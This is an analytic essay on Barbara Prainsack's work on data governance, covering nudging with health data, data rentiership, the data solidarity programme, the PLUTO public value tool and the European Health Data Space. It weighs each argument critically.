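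His main example, which he summarises in a post for the LSE Business Review, is the Australian benefits system known as "Robo-debt". The benefits agency compared people's payments with their annual income, which it assumed they had earned evenly across the year. Someone who worked all summer and claimed benefits in winter could appear to have been overpaid. People who wanted to complain had to use the same online system.

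This was a serious injustice but not slavery, because the agency did not own the claimants or their labour, and they could take it to court. The government conceded in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and later repaid many of the people affected. Chisnall describes a scale that runs from temporary obstacles to total domination, and reserves "slavery" for the far end. Few of his examples meet that standard, and the compulsory fields in online forms are the furthest from it.

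The argument from property is no stronger, because a company that holds a record of what a woman buys can copy or sell the record but cannot sell her. The comparison works better for labour. Athreya's *Slaves to Technology* describes how digital platforms can manipulate and coerce people in precarious work, which is at least the kind of harm that laws against forced labour address.

In her introduction, Prainsack adopts Chisnall's phrase "robotic brutality" for the datafication of people who have no realistic chance to opt out. She is more careful about slavery, writing in *Oil crisis* that "perhaps" such a radical notion is needed. For her, the policy implication is that no institution should own people's digital selves to the extent that those people can no longer author their own lives. One can accept this implication without calling the present situation slavery.

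### Innovation that extracts rents

In *The problem of innovation in technoscientific capitalism*, Birch, Chiappetta and Artyushina (2020) question the desire for more innovation, which even politicians who worry about technology companies usually share. They argue that companies increasingly innovate to obtain economic rents, which are income from controlling something scarce rather than making something new. Personal data have become one of the assets that companies control for this purpose.

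Prainsack's own paper gives an example of how this might work. A diabetic patient controls her insulin pump with a phone app, and the company that made the app legally owns the data. With data from enough patients, the company can predict what other patients will need. A competitor might build an equally good pump and still be unable to match the predictions.

Birch (2020), in *On data rentiership in 'Big Tech'*, contrasts this with the economist Joseph Schumpeter's view that innovation destroys old monopolies. Patents were meant to reward inventors for a limited time. Birch argues that if a company innovates constantly and protects each step, its monopoly becomes permanent.

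That conclusion follows only if the same company keeps winning. OpenAI was not one of the four GAFA companies, yet it now offers a health service. Much of Birch's evidence also isn't about innovation. He cites an estimate that "patent trolls", firms that buy patents to sue people, cost American companies $29 billion in 2011. This is a good argument against the patent system, but patent trolls don't invent anything.

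The insulin pump is both a useful invention and a source of rent, so it makes little sense to be for or against innovation as such. Birch criticizes the Silicon Valley model rather than innovation in general, and he and his co-authors write only that innovation "might be a problem". But in her introduction, Prainsack describes them as concluding that innovation lies at the root of global challenges. She herself asks how innovation could serve the public good again, which assumes that it can.

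In *The promise of precision*, Kuch, Kearnes and Gulson (2020) examine one promise that helps to sell such innovations. In precision farming, sensors and software calculate how much water or fertiliser each plot needs, and similar ideas have spread, unevenly, through medicine and education. Prainsack takes from their paper that power moves from farmers, doctors and teachers to the companies that make the tools. A farmer who no longer judges the soil has to keep paying for the software, which would be a rent in Birch's sense. Kuch and colleagues' own summary is milder and says that precision also builds on what these professions already do. Visser, Sippel and Thiemann (2021), in *Imprecision farming?*, add that hardly anyone had comprehensively examined whether precision farming is as accurate as its promoters claim.

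### Using health data to nudge patients or to improve services

Prainsack's own paper, *The value of healthcare data* (2020), is about how governments should use the health data they hold. One popular answer is to "nudge" patients into healthier habits. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term, define a nudge as a change in how choices are presented that alters behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". It must also be easy to avoid. For example, a canteen can nudge customers towards healthier food by putting fruit at eye level, but not by banning cake.

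Suppose a hospital finds in its data that many people come to the emergency department with minor complaints. It could text them that they would have saved public money by seeing their family doctor. Prainsack would rather use the same data to find out where people cannot get care quickly enough, and expand services there. A hospital that sends the text assumes that the patients chose badly, when perhaps no doctor near them had a free appointment.

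Prainsack has two main objections to nudging. The first is that it is not neutral, although its supporters often present it as helping people do what they already want. Somebody has to decide which behaviour is better, and the decision usually reflects what the authorities want. Choosing to nudge also implies that the problem lies in people's behaviour. The second is that nudging draws attention away from causes such as poverty and stress, and lets governments avoid responsibility for bad outcomes. She connects this to solidarity, because a welfare state supports people in need even if some of them have made bad choices.

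Her most detailed example is an imaginary app for pregnant women who smoke. It shows them how smoking affects a foetus, and they log every cigarette. Those who complete the log receive a moderate payment, and those whose urine tests confirm that they have quit receive counselling and more money. Prainsack objects that the app singles out an already stigmatised group and does nothing about the poverty, poor mental health and smoking partners that make it hard to quit.

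A defender of nudging could point out that this is barely a nudge, because the women are paid and logging every cigarette for months is more than a minor change in how a choice is presented. More importantly, a woman who is pregnant now cannot wait for the government to reduce poverty. If the app helps her quit, her baby benefits this year, and the government can still tackle poverty. Prainsack acknowledges in a note that many supporters now recommend nudging as an addition to regulation, not a replacement.

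Her argument therefore depends on whether nudging crowds out larger reforms. She cites other scholars who say it does, and a government short of money would plausibly prefer a cheap app to better mental health services. But she describes no case of a government dropping a reform because it had a nudge instead. The House of Lords report she cites warned that measures other than regulation are often ineffective "if used in isolation", which is a reason to combine them with regulation.

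The best reply in defence of nudging is that institutions cannot avoid it. Prainsack discusses a proposal to reduce opioid overuse by lowering the default prescription after surgery from 30 tablets to 12. She worries that doctors might simply prescribe two packs, and that the proposal ignores the companies that profit from overprescribing. But the hospital has to set some default, and a default of 30 is also a nudge, towards more opioids. Changing it is a small institutional reform. Even collecting data to improve services can involve a nudge, if patients' records are added to a database unless they opt out. *Towards responsible, lawful and ethical data processing* assesses a British plan to share patient data partly on these grounds, and finds that it needed changes to be acceptable.

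Prainsack does not reject nudging in principle, but she concludes that nobody should assume that using health data to nudge people has public value. She defines public value as clear benefits for some people, society or future generations, without significant and undue harm to anyone. Her conclusion is modest enough for a defender of nudging to accept. It applies equally to the use of data she prefers, since a health service can misread its data too. Prainsack gives policymakers a list of questions to consider before they nudge, but she means it as an aid to reflection, so she does not say how to weigh a healthier baby against the stigma its mother may suffer.

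## Data solidarity: judging data by its use (2022–2026)

The special issue was mostly criticism. A programme came out of a commission on health in the digital age set up by *The Lancet* and the *Financial Times*. Jercich's *Commission urges 'data solidarity' to balance public health, individual rights* reported that the commissioners contrasted governance based on extracting data with governance based on "data solidarity", trust and public participation. In *Data solidarity*, a two-page journal comment for which the commission funded research assistance, Prainsack, El-Sayed and colleagues (2022) outlined what this might mean for law. Their white paper, *Data Solidarity* (2022), gave the details a month later.

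Prainsack uses "solidarity" to mean supporting people with whom one recognises something in common. Applied to data, this means that societies should share the benefits and risks, because everyone helps to produce data and runs some risk from their use. Solidarity differs from sharing data as widely as possible, and may even require people to withhold data from a powerful company.

### Why the type of data is a poor guide

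Data protection law gives special protection to certain types of data, such as health records or information about someone's religion. Prainsack and colleagues argue that innocuous data can do just as much damage. If people who buy sports goods online default on their mortgages more often, a bank might refuse a woman a mortgage because she bought running shoes. An insurer could use measurements of soil toxins, which are not about any person, to charge a whole neighbourhood more. By contrast, a hospital that studies old, de-identified urine samples may put nobody at risk. Prainsack and colleagues therefore want legal protection to depend on what someone does with data, who gains and who might suffer.

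These examples show that the type of data is not enough to judge it by, but type still helps. A clinic knows that it holds psychiatric notes, but it cannot know how someone will use them in ten years, or after a leak like UK Biobank's. Extra security for sensitive records is therefore a sensible precaution against unforeseen uses. The GDPR already takes some account of use, since it ties data to a stated purpose. In *Data solidarity*, El-Sayed, Kickbusch and Prainsack (2025) ask only that use play a more important role, which is easier to defend than ignoring type.

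### Four classes of data use

Prainsack and colleagues sort data uses by benefit and risk, and propose a different response to each class.

| Class | Benefit | Risk | Response | Example from the white paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | Low | Support it with money or lighter rules | A hospital reuses de-identified urine samples for disease research |
| B | Low | Low | Allow it, but return some of the profits to the public | A clothing company tailors advertisements to customers' tastes |
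| C | High | High | Stop it until the risks are acceptable | A charity studies former members of organised crime |
| D | Low | High | Prohibit it, with deterrent fines | A social media company looks for ways to make people who post hate more active |

The first version of the scheme, in the 2022 comment, labelled one axis "public value" and the other "risk", but its definition of public value already excluded grave risks, so nothing could belong in Type C. The later papers mostly avoid this problem by weighing benefits against risks.

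A harder problem is that people will disagree about where a case belongs. In the white paper, Prainsack and colleagues discuss DeepMind's access to patient records at the Royal Free. They note that many people would see a valuable use with acceptable risks, while others would see more harm than good. They do not decide between these views, because they say that would take a more detailed assessment.

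### Support, repair and repayment

The responses rest on three pillars: supporting valuable uses, preventing and repairing harm, and returning part of commercial profits to the public.

Their main example for the first pillar is Findata, a Finnish authority that combines health and social data from different holders and issues permits for research, teaching and product development. Researchers no longer have to apply to each holder separately, but Prainsack and colleagues report long waits, and higher costs for some researchers who now have to pay for secure computing. They also object that Findata does not distinguish between commercial and non-profit applicants. Permits cost between €250 and €3,000, and Prainsack and colleagues would ideally remove cost barriers for research with high public value.

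The second pillar combines bans, protection for whistle-blowers, and the Harm Mitigation Bodies that Prainsack had already proposed, which would help people who cannot prove who harmed them. Similarly, Vienna's patient advocate negotiates with hospitals and can pay up to €100,000 to a patient who cannot sufficiently prove malpractice. The advocate has had trouble getting files from powerful bodies such as the city's medical chamber, so Prainsack and colleagues want the law to compel cooperation. They also suggest that multinational companies could set up their own Harm Mitigation Bodies. This seems a mistake, because a company that judges complaints about itself has a reason to reject them.

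The third pillar is mainly about tax. Someone who pays money for an online service usually pays tax on the purchase, but someone who provides data instead does not. Prainsack and colleagues consider taxing either the data companies hold or how they use it. Taxing data holdings is difficult because a company can collect data in one country and store it in another. Taxing use requires authorities to count uses and separate Type B from the rest. France has taxed large companies' digital revenue since 2019, so a cruder tax is feasible, but it applies regardless of public value.

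A tax on Type B alone would miss some of the largest profits. If a company trains a safe and very useful diagnostic model on hospital records, that use belongs in Type A and the company owes nothing, although the public supplied the records. Every company would also have a reason to claim its work has public value. Prainsack and colleagues expect powerful companies to make this claim, and suggest demanding more evidence from large companies than from small ones.

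Binding benefit-sharing agreements are the alternative to a tax. Mining companies sign such agreements with nearby communities and may owe them royalties, jobs or roads. A company that mines data might have to supply prepared datasets free of charge, or tell people which of their online activities lower their credit scores. Prainsack and colleagues acknowledge that it is much less clear which community should sign for a dataset about millions of people than for a mine.

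### Scoring public value with PLUTO

Data solidarity requires someone to judge how beneficial and how risky a data use is. PLUTO, the Public Value Assessment Tool, is a free online questionnaire that Prainsack's group built for this purpose. Its 25 questions cover the data user, the benefits, the risks, and the institution's safeguards. The tool then plots the case on a chart of risk and benefit, which places it in one of the four classes, and suggests ways to improve the result.

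In *PLUTO*, Koesten, Gyarmati and colleagues (2025) explain that experts weight each answer by hand and publish their reasons. For example, an organisation gets two points in its favour on the risk axis if it has a procedure for answering public requests for information, and two points against if it does not. "I don't know" and answers that users write in themselves do not count. The software then rescales each total to a range from −1 to 1. In the standard formula for this, a total *x* becomes 2(*x* − min)/(max − min) − 1, where min and max are the lowest and highest possible totals.

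The team asked 42 experts for comments in 2023, and 16 replied. Too many results were landing in Type C, even when people chose their answers to get a different type. Rescaling solved this by spreading the results more evenly, but an even spread is not evidence that the results are accurate. If the border between low and high risk is at zero, it lies halfway between the lowest and highest possible scores, and there is no reason to think unacceptable risk begins exactly there.

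El-Sayed and colleagues also tried PLUTO on real cases and adjusted its weights so that the scores matched qualitative assessments of benefit and risk. This makes the tool more consistent, but matching the assessments cannot show that they were right.

After the launch in October 2023, the team went through the questions with 24 experts in Berlin. One of them thought a question about low- and middle-income countries sounded like "the Global North speaking to the Global South". The team used to ask about an organisation's track record in such countries, and now asks whether the data use could plausibly benefit people there.

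### A hospital's scans

Koesten and colleagues later had twelve non-specialists assess an imaginary company, Diagnosys AI. The company requests X-rays and CT scans from a public hospital network, with patients' names removed, to improve diagnostic software it will sell.

The company does reasonably well on some questions about the data user. It is medium-sized, publishes a yearly report on the project and answers requests for information. But its motives are largely commercial. The benefits would go mainly to the company and the healthcare providers that buy the software, with possible gains for patients. The company has no plans to help poorer countries.

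The risks are more serious. Somebody might work out who the patients are, or the software might misdiagnose people. Critics have already found it slightly less accurate for some groups, so it could worsen health inequalities. The safeguards are also poor. Diagnosys AI has no process for monitoring wider harm once the software is in use, cannot withdraw it immediately across the network, and leaves patients to complain to the hospital.

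Koesten and colleagues designed the case to be Type D, which the law should prohibit. This seems harsh for software that might help doctors find disease, especially since the company could fix many of the problems that count against it. The company could check the software's errors for each group of patients, set up a complaints procedure and add a way to switch the software off. These changes would move the case towards Type B, where the company would owe the public a share of its profits. To reach Type A, it would have to spread the benefits further, perhaps by charging a lower price to the hospitals that supplied the scans. Here PLUTO seems more useful as a checklist for a hospital negotiating with a company than as a test for a ban.

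Adding up points is a particular weakness in such a test, because good procedures can offset a grave danger. Prainsack's definition of public value rules out any use that causes significant and undue harm to anyone, whereas PLUTO counts harm as one negative factor among several. A company could earn points for its reports and risk assessments while its software ruined a few people's lives.

PLUTO scores the user of the data as well as the use. Large, well-resourced organisations generally have to do more to get the same result, so a multinational and a small charity could do the same thing with the same data and receive different scores. This follows from Prainsack's concern with power, and a company with many other datasets may be able to do more harm.

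### Self-assessment and regulation

The twelve testers found PLUTO very easy to use, giving it an average of 91.67 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. One was pleased that "the tool basically does the ethical judgment". Koesten and colleagues count this as empowerment, but it is close to the tick-box exercise that El-Sayed and colleagues warn against. They want PLUTO to support a structured debate.

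El-Sayed and colleagues concede that answers to PLUTO's questions are partly subjective and that any such tool simplifies what it measures. They mention a company whose targeted advertisements lead people to buy more sustainable products, a benefit that PLUTO may not capture. Early reviewers also asked whether anyone should trust what companies say about their own data practices.

Because PLUTO's weights are published, users can easily work out which answers earn a good score. Koesten and colleagues decided against protecting the tool from such gaming, because it is for self-assessment and the result has no consequences. Yet El-Sayed and colleagues suggest that public bodies could use a tool based on PLUTO to prioritise requests for data, and that regulators could refuse licences to harmful projects. Such uses would give companies good reason to game it. Koesten and colleagues accept that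 regulators would need audits, and leave their design to future work. El-Sayed, Prainsack and colleagues (2023) still warn on the tool's website, *PLUTO*, against using it as the sole basis for any decision.

### Voluntary sharing where the state is weak

The University of Cape Town's *What is Data Solidarity?* (2025) describes a webinar with Prainsack in which Nchangwi Munung challenged another part of the programme. Prainsack distinguishes binding benefit-sharing from corporate social responsibility, in which a company decides what to give. Munung replied that African institutions often cannot demand more than companies choose to give. Her example was Investec and Mediclinic, which offer genetic testing to South African clients and so accumulate data in a region where researchers have too little. If the state cannot easily tax the companies or force them to share, encouraging them to share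 voluntarily might be a realistic start.

The university's account of the debate warns that this could become "solidarity-washing", with companies choosing which communities to help and what counts as a benefit. The danger is real, but it has to be compared with what researchers would otherwise get, which may be nothing. Prainsack's stricter position is better suited to countries with strong tax authorities. The concern that voluntary gifts will displace binding rules resembles her worry about nudging, and both need evidence.

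### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU law in force since March 2025, governs patients' access to their electronic health records and the reuse of those records. In an interview with ICT&Health, *'My data' over 'our data.' Why do we need data solidarity?* (2025), Prainsack acknowledged that the law contains good things but called it a missed opportunity. She said it makes data easier for companies to reuse but contains very little on how they will share the profits. She also thought it gives too little weight to unequal power between citizens and corporations.

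The case for the law is much like the case for Findata. Researchers will apply to a national access body instead of negotiating with every hospital, and analyse the data in a secure environment. Patients can opt out. The law also lists permitted purposes and forbids others, such as advertising and insurance decisions. To that extent it already regulates data by their use, as Prainsack wants.

Her criticism about money is stronger. The law allows fees that reflect the cost of providing data, which differ from a share of what a company earns from the data. Prainsack suggests charging licensing fees or levies to companies that profit from large-scale analysis of health data, and putting the proceeds into funds for public health or digital literacy. Unlike a tax on Type B, such a levy could also apply to companies whose products are valuable. An upfront fee might deter a small company that has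 earned nothing yet, so a share of later profits would probably be better.

She would also require a public value assessment for every reuse of health data, and recommends PLUTO as a template. This requirement is in tension with the first pillar, which is supposed to remove red tape from valuable research, and Findata's waiting times suggest that another step would cause more delay. A short assessment for low-risk academic projects and a full one for large companies might avoid most of that delay. Most of the law's rules on reuse apply only from March 2029, so as of late 2026 nobody has seen how they work.

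### Who has taken it up

In October 2025 Prainsack and colleagues launched a 51-page guide at a health policy conference in Gastein, Austria, as the University of Vienna announced in *New publication* (2025). The guide, DTH-Lab's *Putting data solidarity into practice* (2025), has separate advice for local and national policymakers, businesses and charities, along with chapters on Harm Mitigation Bodies and benefit-sharing agreements. (DTH-Lab is the Digital Transformations for Health Lab in Geneva, which supports the work.)

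There is little evidence that organisations have adopted PLUTO. Koesten and colleagues mention a Kenyan non-profit and some European public health bodies that are interested in implementing it, but do not name them or report any results. The University of Vienna also lists a demonstration of the tool at the UN World Data Forum in 2024. Koesten and colleagues say the tool works best for organisations willing to reflect on what they do, and that secretive ones may not release the information it requires. The companies that worried Prainsack in her essay on the iLeviathan are therefore among the least likely to use it well.

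Kickbusch and Prainsack (2023) also tried to influence international law. *Against data individualism* argued that a global pandemic accord should base its data governance on data solidarity. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025. It provides for countries to share pathogen samples and sequence data in return for benefits such as vaccines, which resembles the third pillar. The members left the details to later negotiations. The idea of such an exchange is much older than data solidarity, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

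### AI and the power of technology companies

In a 2024 interview for the Wissenschaftskolleg, an institute for advanced study in Berlin, Prainsack described large language models as critical infrastructure and found it astounding that states invest so little in their own. Public bodies increasingly depend on systems they neither control nor understand, and in her view they lose expertise as well as democratic control. She wants governments to pay for models that stay in public ownership.

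Training a leading model is expensive, and a public one might well be worse than commercial ones. A government can also run a model with downloadable weights on its own servers, controlling the system without paying to train it. It would still depend on the model's developer for the next version, so this only partly addresses Prainsack's concern.

This concern is hard to express in PLUTO, which assesses one data use at a time. A company might supply software to a tax office, a hospital and a school. Each contract could have high benefits and low risks, but together they could leave the state unable to function without the company.

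In the same interview, Prainsack blamed weak regulation partly on "regulatory capture", where rule-makers become too close to those who profit from the rules. She said that lobbyists take jobs with the companies whose interests they used to represent, and that the companies also recruit from parliaments and civil society organisations. She expects people to look back on the harm these companies do as they now look back on Big Tobacco, though she grants that digital technology has many benefits and that the comparison is imperfect. In the April 2025 interview with ICT&Health, she warned of "tech oligarchs" who want to replace government with computers they control.

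If Prainsack is right about capture, it is a problem for data solidarity too, because the same governments would have to impose the bans, collect the taxes and decide which uses have public value. Her answer is to include citizens in the bodies that evaluate and monitor data use. Citizens' representatives would be harder to capture if they had their own budget and staff, since they would otherwise depend on officials and companies for most of their information.
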